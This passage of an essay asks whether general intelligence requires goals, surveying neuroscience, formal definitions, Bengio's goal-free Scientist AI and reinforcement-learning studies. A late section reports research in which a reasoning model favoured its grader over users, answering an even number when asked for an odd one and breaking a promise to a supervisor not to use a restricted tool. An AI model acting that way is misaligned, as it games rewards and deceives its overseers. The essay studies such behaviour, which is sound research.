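Direct evidence about development is scarce. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Like people injured as adults, they made disastrous decisions despite normal basic cognitive abilities. But patients injured as adults can usually still explain how one ought to behave, whereas these two could not reason properly about social and moral questions and seemed never to have learned the rules. So damage that spares this knowledge in an adult can prevent a child from acquiring it. The loss was selective,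 however, since their basic abilities had developed and both had kept the deeper circuitry for hunger, fear and movement.

Some children are born with very little ability to make dopamine because they lack an enzyme called AADC. Without treatment, those with the severe form usually never learn to sit, walk or speak. A gene therapy approved in Europe in 2022 restores the enzyme in the putamen, and treated children have gained both movement and some cognitive skills. These cases don't prove that intelligence needs motivation to develop, because nobody can tell how much of the children's delay comes from a lack of drive. The same enzyme also makes serotonin, and children who can barely control their bodies have few ways of learning, however curious they are.

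The mice present the same difficulty. Their circuits formed without dopamine, but they learned the maze only after daily L-DOPA had kept them alive and active through most of their growth. No experiment has raised an animal to maturity without any motivation. It is hard to see how one could, because the animal would not feed, move or attend to anything, so someone would have to supply both its food and its experience.

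## Are there reasons apart from evolution to think general intelligence needs goals?

People supply a machine's electricity and can supply its data, so it doesn't need motivation to keep running or gain experience. But there are several arguments, unrelated to evolution, that even a machine needs goals to be generally intelligent. The meaning of "goals" varies among them, and some would show only that a machine needs a score or a task from outside.

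### Definitions that mention goals

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, endorsed this definition in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton called having a goal the essence of intelligence and said that predicting the next word of a text is not a real goal because it doesn't change the world.

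Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned a similar definition into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

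An agent's intelligence is then a weighted sum of its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it can only play chess. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

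The formula requires less of the agent than the definition suggests. The environment supplies the reward, so the agent needs no hunger or curiosity of its own, and Legg and Hutter place no limits on how the agent works inside. To score well in unfamiliar environments, it would probably have to represent the outcomes that bring reward and act to reach them. But those goals would come from the environment and change whenever it did. The definition therefore establishes a need for a reward signal or a task from outside, but not for innate drives or lasting goals of the agent's own.

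We also don't have to accept the definition. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but object that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. That is true of a system that never does anything, but a system that answers questions shows its intelligence whenever somebody else has a use for the answer. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that AGI might arise from principles quite unlike human agency, and that researchers should not restrict themselves to building agents. Legg and Hutter themselves later co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that informally describes superintelligence without mentioning goals, as a system more cognitively capable than large organisations of people.

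Sutton has also defended the hypothesis that "reward is enough". According to this hypothesis, agents can develop general intelligence even from simple rewards if their environment is complex enough (Rajagopal, 2023, *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*). If so, pursuing reward is one route to general intelligence, but there may be others.

AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score under Legg and Hutter's formula, works in two stages. It first considers every hypothesis about its environment that fits what it has seen, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The first stage only makes predictions, and someone could use them without building the second. But AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. A real system can't consider every hypothesis, so it has to decide what to think about, which AIXI never has to do.

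### Choosing what to think about

Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a system with limited time should make that decision. They treated each piece of thinking as an action. Its value is how much it is expected to improve the system's final choice, compared with choosing now, minus what the system loses by spending the time.

Suppose a system is trying to prove a conjecture, and its scoring awards 100 points for a proof and deducts 5 points for each hour of search. It can follow two lines of search, each of which takes an hour. The first has a 30 per cent chance of success, so its value is 0.3 × 100 − 5, or 25 points. The second has a 10 per cent chance and is worth 5 points, so the system should start with the first. If the first line took six hours, the deduction would rise to 30 points and its value would fall to zero, so the system should start with the second instead.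 An hour-long search that could only confirm what the system already knew would be worth −5 points.

All of these calculations require the 100 points. If every outcome is equally good, a system has no reason to choose one line of search over another, or to search at all. This argument is better than the one from definitions because it applies to any reasoner with limited time, which includes every physical reasoner.

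However, the points can reward accuracy alone. Suppose the system must state the probability that the conjecture is true, and its penalty is the square of its error. If it gives 50 per cent, the error is 0.5 either way, so the penalty is 0.25. The first line of search has a 30 per cent chance of finding a proof, which would reduce the penalty to zero. If it fails, the system should lower its probability to about 29 per cent, because failure is more likely if the conjecture is false. The average penalty after this search is 0.143.

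| Search | Chance of settling the question | Expected penalty afterwards | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.250 | 0 |
| First line, for a proof | 30% | 0.143 | 0.107 |
| Second line, for a proof | 10% | 0.222 | 0.028 |
| For a counterexample | 30% | 0.143 | 0.107 |

The first line of reasoning is still better than the second, and searching for a counterexample is just as valuable as an equally promising search for a proof, so the system can rank its thoughts without wanting the conjecture to be true. Russell and Wefald's analysis shows that a limited reasoner needs some standard for ranking thoughts, but a user can supply that standard along with the question. The standard doesn't have to include any preference about the world, as long as the system can't improve its score by changing the facts.

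A related argument is about the direction of the search. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million six-step plans, and a planner that works forward from the present may have to consider a great many of them. O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, argue that it is more tractable to start from an active goal and reason backwards to the actions that would achieve it. They propose that the human brain is organised this way, and that people find it unpleasant to have no active goal.

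O'Reilly and colleagues use "goal" in an emotional sense, in which achieving a goal brings satisfaction and obstacles cause frustration or anger. But the reduction in computation comes from having a fixed end point. A theorem provides one even if the system trying to prove it feels nothing, so the argument supports a need for tasks more than a need for emotional goals.

### Can a system learn to think by prediction alone?

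Byrnes doubts that a system trained only to predict could become very capable, although he was once enthusiastic about building one as a safe tool. He pictures the cortex as a large collection of small models that compete for influence. A model gains influence when its predictions come true and when it leads to reward. Byrnes asks what a brain would lose if reward no longer affected which models gained influence.

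He answers that it could no longer choose between self-fulfilling hypotheses. If a prediction controls an arm, "I will raise my arm" and "I will keep my arm still" would each come true, so accuracy can't favour either. A system that only answers questions has the same difficulty with its own thoughts. Faced with a hard equation, it might predict that it will try a substitution next, or that it will go on rearranging terms for another hour. If it then does whatever it predicted, either prediction will be correct.

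Byrnes therefore thinks prediction alone can't teach a system to break a problem into parts, brainstorm or abandon a dead end. The answer to an easy question may come to mind without these habits, but hard problems require them. He is not certain, and allows that somebody might find a way to manage without rewards.

One possible way is to have the system predict results as well as its own next thought. For example, it might predict that a substitution will give the answer within ten lines. By checking such predictions, it can learn which methods work on which equations. Something still has to choose the method with the best forecast, but a fixed rule could do that, using the accuracy of the final answer as its standard. That standard is effectively a reward signal, but it rewards good thinking, and a system could receive it without preferring any state of the outside world.

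A learner without goals could also acquire good habits of thought from written text. People have published huge numbers of worked solutions, and a system that learns to predict them also learns which steps experts take next. The writers, in pursuing their own goals, have already sorted the good strategies from the bad. It is less clear how such a system would find better strategies than the writers had.

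Rewarding good thinking also carries a risk. A system rewarded for correct answers could come to value whatever helps produce them, much as approval spreads backwards in Byrnes's example of the Mars colony. It might then pursue more computing time as a goal. If Byrnes is right, a capable thinker needs a reward signal, which may or may not give it represented goals of its own.

Byrnes's argument about curiosity is about an earlier stage, when a learner knows almost nothing. A baby that found faces no more interesting than a blank wall would learn little about people, so he thinks an inborn drive has to direct its attention, at least at first.

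Curiosity can hinder learning if it doesn't distinguish what is unpredictable from what the learner could come to understand. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues reported an experiment with agents that received rewards for encountering things they could not predict. When the researchers put a television showing random images in a maze, the agents learned much more slowly, because the images never stopped being surprising.

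At most, Byrnes's argument establishes that a learner needs an innate drive for a while, and only if it gathers its own data.

### Relevance and living bodies

Accuracy is a simpler standard than the needs that govern an animal's behaviour, and some writers think it is too simple for general intelligence. In *Why Robots Will Have Emotions* (1981), Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot in a complicated world would need something like emotions. It would have many motives, limited time and incomplete knowledge. New motives would arise while it was acting on old ones, so it would need to rank them and let urgent ones interrupt. For example, a robot that notices a fire while counting boxes should stop counting. Sloman and Croucher thought that emotions arise when one motive disturbs the processes that serve another.

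The argument assumes that the robot has motives, so it can't show that an intelligent system needs them. It does show that a system with many jobs needs a way to manage them. But an ordinary operating system, which nobody thinks has motives, ranks programs by priority and interrupts one to run another.

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits, as animals do through homeostasis. They suggested that this might give machines a source of motivation and a new way to evaluate their own behaviour, similar to feelings. But the proposal doesn't show that this is the only way a machine could evaluate its behaviour. A system that answers chemistry questions, for example, could judge its answers by whether they are correct.

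Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues make the bolder claim that no algorithm can, in general, pick out what is relevant to a problem. They distinguish "small worlds", such as chess, in which someone has already defined the problem and the possible moves, from the "large world" in which organisms live. In a large world, almost anything could bear on a problem, so an organism has to pick out what is relevant before it can reason about the problem. They argue that organisms can do this because they have to keep themselves alive, which makes some things good for them and others bad.

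The philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story in 1984 that shows how hard the problem is. A robot learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but fails to work out that the bomb, which is also on the wagon, will come with it. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to ignore irrelevant consequences, sits outside the room identifying thousands of them and ignoring each one.

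All three robots had a clear goal but could not tell which facts were relevant to it, so having a goal is not enough to solve the problem of relevance. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the designers gave the robots this goal, whereas an organism's goal comes from the way it makes and maintains itself.

It is also unclear why relevance has to depend on the interests of the system that judges it. When a patient describes a dozen symptoms, a doctor can pick out the two that matter to the patient's health, whatever the doctor wants. A machine might learn to do the same from many examples of what people have found relevant. The doctor is also a living being, so the example doesn't refute Jaeger and colleagues. But their argument depends on the premise that no algorithm could judge relevance, and the performance of actual machines is evidence about whether that premise is true.

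If Jaeger and colleagues are right, the goal that general intelligence needs is an organism's own interest in continuing to exist. Adding rewards, drives or represented goals to a computer would therefore not make it generally intelligent, which is a stronger conclusion than most people who think AI needs goals would like.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks a very capable AI could work without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it.

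One account divides agency into intelligence, the range of actions available to a system, and goal-directedness. On this account, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to sort photographs purely by fitting the evidence has no such preference, but it would if engineers arbitrarily gave one category twice the weight of another. By this definition, a system that values a proof and a counterexample equally is not goal-directed.

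The design combines a world model with an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that could explain the data. The inference machine estimates the probability of an answer by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial weight, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

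Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. The simpler one predicts a 10 per cent chance that a drug will cause harm, while the other takes three more bits to state and predicts a 90 per cent chance. The simpler theory therefore gets eight times the weight, and the machine should report (8 × 10% + 1 × 90%) / 9, or about 19 per cent. A system that used only the simpler theory would report 10 per cent.

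Bengio and colleagues expect the separate world model to reduce the amount of data the system needs. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing well takes a large neural network. A program given the rules can generate its own practice games, and a Scientist AI could similarly use its theories to generate training examples for the inference machine.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry that a system trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human drives. Their Predictor would therefore treat most text as a record that somebody said something. "This drug is safe" would become "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe", which can be true even if the drug is dangerous. To estimate whether the drug is safe, the system would weigh possible explanations for the statement, including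 that the drug is safe and that the manufacturer wants to sell it. The Predictor would thus treat people's goals as facts about the world, and would have no reason to adopt them.

Engineers would also train the Predictor without regard to the consequences of its predictions. They would use a fixed set of data and would never choose one version over another because of what happened after people used its answers. The Predictor would keep no memory from one question to the next. Later events could become data for a future version, but only as ordinary observations.

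The system could still think before answering. A component called the Explainer would propose intermediate statements, such as the steps in a proof sketch, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that each was true. If a component learned to search databases or run programs, its training would count either action as successful when it made predictions more accurate. This accuracy standard could answer Russell and Wefald's problem of choosing what to think about.

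### How it would choose experiments

A scientist also has to decide what to find out. The 2025 proposal is to choose experiments by their information gain, or how much they are likely to reduce uncertainty about competing theories. If there are four equally probable theories, identifying the right one would take two well-chosen yes-or-no questions, or two bits of information.

| Experiment | Expected information gain |
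|---|---|
| Two theories predict one result and two predict the other | 1 bit |
| One theory predicts one result and three predict the other | 0.81 bits |
| All four theories predict the same result | 0 bits |

The first experiment is the best because it eliminates two theories whatever the result. Judging experiments by how much information they provide about which theory is right also avoids the problem of the television in the maze. If all four theories agree that the images are random, watching them provides no such information.

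Calculating the gain for every possible experiment would take too long, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to estimate it. The system would repeatedly pick an experiment and a plausible theory, then simulate the result the theory predicts. A second network would learn to propose experiments, favouring the most informative. After the Scientist AI had checked the proposals for danger, people could carry them out and add the results to the data.

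This replaces the curiosity drive with a calculation that still resembles a goal. A system that proposes an experiment for the knowledge it would bring chooses it by its expected outcome, much as Monty does when it moves a sensor to find out whether an object is a mug. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a system might tamper with its sources of information. They would forbid experiments that involve tampering, and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

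Information gain also doesn't determine which subjects are worth studying. Counting the pebbles on a beach could yield more bits of information than testing a cancer drug. People would have to choose the questions, and Lee would probably say that the intelligence was therefore theirs, whereas under the plainer definition they would have supplied only the problem.

### Objections to the Scientist AI

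A prediction can change the outcome if people act on it. Suppose the system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces that failure is likely, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it announces that failure is unlikely, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy provides no reason to choose between them.

This is Byrnes's problem of self-fulfilling hypotheses on a larger scale. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world, but that forecast may be wrong once people see it. In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 design, the Predictor can estimate the effects of each possible announcement. Separate code that doesn't learn then chooses an announcement using criteria that people have written and checked, so the Predictor doesn't have to choose.

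A predictor that aimed to be accurate over the long run would be more dangerous, because it could improve its record by making the world more predictable. Almost any lasting aim would also give it a reason to protect itself. The reply is that training would never reward the Predictor for such effects. Training might still accidentally produce a predictor with a hidden goal. The 2026 paper proves a limit on how likely this is, under certain assumptions.

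The proof covers harms that require very large errors or many coordinated ones, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a dangerous plan to be safe. Let *R* be the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any one level of accuracy before training, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*. For example, with invented figures, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

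The result is reassuring only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because very few possible Predictors would make exactly the errors a harmful plan would require. They expect *C* to be modest because nothing in training singles out dangerous Predictors, but they accept that these Predictors might happen to share features that training favours.

It is unclear whether the design could produce general intelligence. Its accuracy guarantees hold only as data and computing power increase without limit. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had applied the methods for generating theories only to short theories in particular fields, and had not yet shown that the methods could scale up. Byrnes could also object that an Explainer with accuracy as its only standard might never learn to think well enough. The proposal describes how a goal-free general intelligence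 might work, but doesn't show that one is possible.

Another objection is that useful systems have to act, for example by running experiments and adapting to the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code, or people, can do the acting while the Predictor remains without goals. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin compared the Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Bengio described plans to build an agent from the Predictor by using it to estimate how likely each action would be to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. That agent would have goals in the ordinary sense, but people would have added them to a system that had learned about the world without them. Hawkins describes a similar separation between the map and its use.

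Some critics doubt that the separation would last. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an informal critique, argues that the system would become misaligned in the same ways as AI agents, behaving differently from what people intended. It also questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself, which seems a fair worry if the AI has much influence on that world.

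It might be hard to tell who was right by examining a finished system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers attempts to detect goals from a system's behaviour and from its internal states, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. If so, the case for believing that a Scientist AI had no goals would depend heavily on its training.

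## What do current AI systems show about intelligence without goals?

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. In *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, Linford (2026) reports that dozens of people ran the check on their own machines and that volunteer mathematicians certified the proof within a day. The same month, according to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its AI's proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematics behind the forces in atomic nuclei. The other half is still open.

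AI systems also work as agents, taking a series of actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build an iPhone app and get it published. The app reached Apple's App Store for about $1,000, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). Development took 45 minutes and accounted for $25 of the cost.

Current AI systems have no hypothalamus, do not get hungry, and do not descend from organisms that had to find food. They therefore refute any version of the argument that requires the inherited circuitry itself for intelligence, much as Zador and LeCun would have expected of systems that did not evolve. Octopuses had already shown that an animal can be intelligent with different circuits, but unlike AI systems, they still need to eat.

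But the proofs don't show that intelligence can exist without goals. People chose the problems, which matters under Lee's definition of intelligence but not under the plainer one. The more serious problem is that developers train the strongest systems partly by reinforcement learning. Rewards may have been essential to these systems' abilities and may have given them represented goals.

### What does each stage of training contribute?

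Pretraining produces a base model, which developers often train on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) before they begin reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against a set of tests, then gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

If a base model can already do what it does after reinforcement learning, its abilities cannot have come from the rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after that training. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

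Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises its success on A to 90 per cent, but the model no longer solves B at all.

| Attempts at each problem (*k*) | Base model's pass@*k* | Pass@*k* after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

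The trained model is four times as good on the first attempt. But the base model has only a 0.98^256, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of failing problem B 256 times in a row, so with that many attempts it almost always solves both problems.

Real models behaved in much the same way. Yue and colleagues compared several families of models on mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base versions overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more within 128 attempts than its reinforcement-trained counterpart. During one training run, the share of training problems the model solved on its first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

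A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level questions that it had solved only rarely, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, because code has to pass every test.

They conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ways to reason. This counts against Byrnes's suggestion that a system cannot learn to think well by prediction alone. The base models' correct answers to hard competition problems were often long and included checking and reconsidering earlier steps. Still, the models had learned these habits from people who had goals.

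Pass@256 is also a generous measure of ability, because a correct answer among 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. A proof checker can identify a correct proof without preferring any state of the world, but no such checker exists for business plans.

Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed in about one attempt in 23,000, while one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. Real systems can notice and repair their mistakes, so the true difference is smaller. But on a long task, making good steps more likely can turn a model that almost never succeeds into one that often does, even if the base model could already produce every step.

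Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The distillation itself used no rewards, but DeepSeek-R1 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether rewards were necessary at some stage.

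Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning alone can extend the range. Yue and colleagues left open what would happen with much more of it, and thought that better exploration or many turns of interaction with an environment might help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its title that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. The order of problems might matter because a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward for it, so training has nothing to reinforce. Easier problems might first teach it some of the steps.

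Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, studied where the gains from reinforcement learning come from in search agents, which answer questions by looking things up. The training raised these agents' scores by up to 32 points. Selvendran divided the work into four jobs: reasoning, deciding whether to search again or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. For each question, Selvendran assigned each job to either the trained or the untrained version of an agent, and tested all 16 combinations.

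Better search queries accounted for at most 15 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Smaller base models gained mostly because reasoning and deciding when to search improved together. In larger models, and in those that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from better answer extraction. Some of what looks like greater intelligence after reinforcement learning is therefore the agent more reliably reporting what it has found.

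For models of this size, pretraining seems to supply most of the ability, and reinforcement learning makes it dependable. The models behind the 2026 proofs are far more capable, and reinforcement learning may have contributed more to their abilities.

### Measuring a goal from the outside

Even if rewards add little to what a model can do, they might give it goals. Testing this requires a way to tell whether a system has a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose a formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system scores highly for a goal if its behaviour is much easier to predict on the assumption that it pursues that goal.

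To apply the measure, a researcher picks a candidate goal, such as getting cheese, and imagines agents that achieve it to various degrees but otherwise act as randomly as possible, so that the goal is the only assumption about their behavior. The score is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the real system's choices than random guessing does.

For example, suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between left and right. It can see the cheese, which is equally often on either side. If the mouse guesses at random, it picks each side with probability one half.

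| What the mouse does | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit per choice |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits per choice |
| Always turns left | 0 bits |

The middle figure is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), which is the average improvement in prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for goals about anything it cannot influence, so the mouse scores zero for the goal of sunshine. They also address an old problem with inferring goals from behaviour, which is that any behaviour looks perfectly goal-directed if the goal is strange enough. For example, a mouse that always turns left perfectly achieves the goal of turning left. The measure avoids this problem by letting researchers count only goals about outcomes, such as who ends up with the cheese, and exclude goals about the actions themselves.

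A thermostat would still score well for the goal of keeping a room warm, because we can predict when it switches on the heating by assuming it has that goal. The score measures how useful it is to describe a system as having a goal, so a system can score well without an internal state that meets the stricter definition of a represented goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in small simulated environments, and they hope to extend it to the internal states of neural networks.

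For language models, researchers have mostly used more direct tests. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. They measured a model's skill at the parts of a task, used this to predict how well it should do on the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the prediction, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

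That tests how well a model pursues someone else's goal. The model Sen Sharma and colleagues examined also got its goal from the prompt. To find a goal that a model has apart from the prompt, researchers need a case in which that goal conflicts with the user's request.

### Models that side with their grader

Researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, have constructed such cases. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second habit reward-seeking. The two habits produce identical behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

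Some of the evidence is easy to interpret. Researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, for a random odd number. The request also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader was rewarding even numbers. The model discussed the conflict in its written reasoning and answered 4.

But a model can act on what it has learned about graders without writing anything about them, and it may treat a note in the prompt as a trick. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the model the information through training. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards a certain style of code, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then wrote code.

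The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the copy whose grader likes the style used it 70 per cent of the time, and the copy whose grader dislikes it used it 20 per cent of the time, the difference would be 50 percentage points in the direction the graders prefer. Using two copies matters because a single set of documents might make a model use the style simply by mentioning it so often.

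The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set other authorities against one another, such as users against developers, so the model had not just become more obedient to everyone.

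In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want tasks finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
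|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A method like this could easily measure something other than what it was meant to, so the researchers also tried it on models whose habits they knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes three copies of an open model trained to flatter users, graders and OpenAI's leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, each copy's largest gap favoured the authority it had learned to flatter. A model that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

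Late o3 seems to come close to meeting the definition of a represented goal. The grader's approval is an outcome, the model represents it, and changing what the model has learned about it changes what the model does. This goal cannot come entirely from the prompt, because the user and the supervisor were asking for something else. So the model is not simply doing what the user says, even if it has only learned to read "what the grader rewards" as the definition of its task and has no goals between tasks.

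Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know why a model seeks reward. Their definition covers a model that values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that many people who saw o3's reasoning thought the model simply wanted reward on the task in front of it, but says "we can't tell what it is". Højmark and colleagues also allow that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. For example, it might think about graders while programming and ignore them in conversation.

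The effect is not universal, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried and failed to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too little information about how models like it learn, to discover the strategy. Whatever the reason, a model can go through reinforcement learning without measurably becoming a reward-seeker.

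### Training as a kind of selection

Several researchers have begun to explain such differences with mathematics from evolutionary biology. Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection in that it makes a model's behaviours more or less common according to how much reward they bring.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for the push that a behaviour receives from each batch of training:

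Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that include the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behaviour found in 10 per cent of attempts is reinforced ten times as strongly as an equally successful one found in 1 per cent, and a behaviour that never occurs is not reinforced at all. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that rewards mostly amplify what a base model can already do. The report found that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict its behaviour afterwards, but that some habits became much more or less common.

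A habit can spread even if it contributes nothing to success. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and gets five right, and four of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones happen to mention a grader. If training kept only the correct attempts, the share that mention a grader would rise from 50 to 80 per cent, whether or not thinking about graders had helped. Geneticists call this hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one.

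*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked selection on features of a model's internal activity as the model learned to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers treated these features as traits and used the Price equation, which biologists use to separate the effect of selection on a trait from other causes of change. They trained only the later parts of the model, so the way earlier parts produced the features could not change and any shift had to come from selection. Features that initially accompanied correct answers became more common, and those that accompanied wrong answers became rarer.

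Reward-seeking may have a special advantage, because a model that can work out what a grader wants can use the same method on every task. *Physics of RL*, an informal essay, explores this with a toy model. It sorts a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on "local skill", meaning tricks that work on one kind of task. The average reward is then

*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

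where *p* is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, *S* is their average reward, and *L* is the average reward of the rest. If *S* is larger than *L*, training increases *p*. But training also improves the local skill, and if *L* catches up while *p* is still tiny, the pressure towards reward-seeking disappears before it has had much effect.

Which of these dominates depends on how varied the training tasks are. Suppose developers run 1,000 rounds of training. If they use them all on one kind of task, the local skill for that task gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If they spread them over 100 kinds of task, each local skill gets only ten rounds, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards still gets all 1,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking becomes dominant once the number of tasks passes a threshold, which is higher the rarer reward-seeking was at the start.

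A more formal theory suggests the same conclusion. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

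Varied training should favour arithmetic, careful reading and checking one's work as well as reward-seeking. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic is useful on many tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The toy model leaves this out because it assumes that nothing transfers better than reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* accepts that a system could in principle learn which actions bring reward without ever representing reward.

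### Goals that ability requires and goals that training leaves behind

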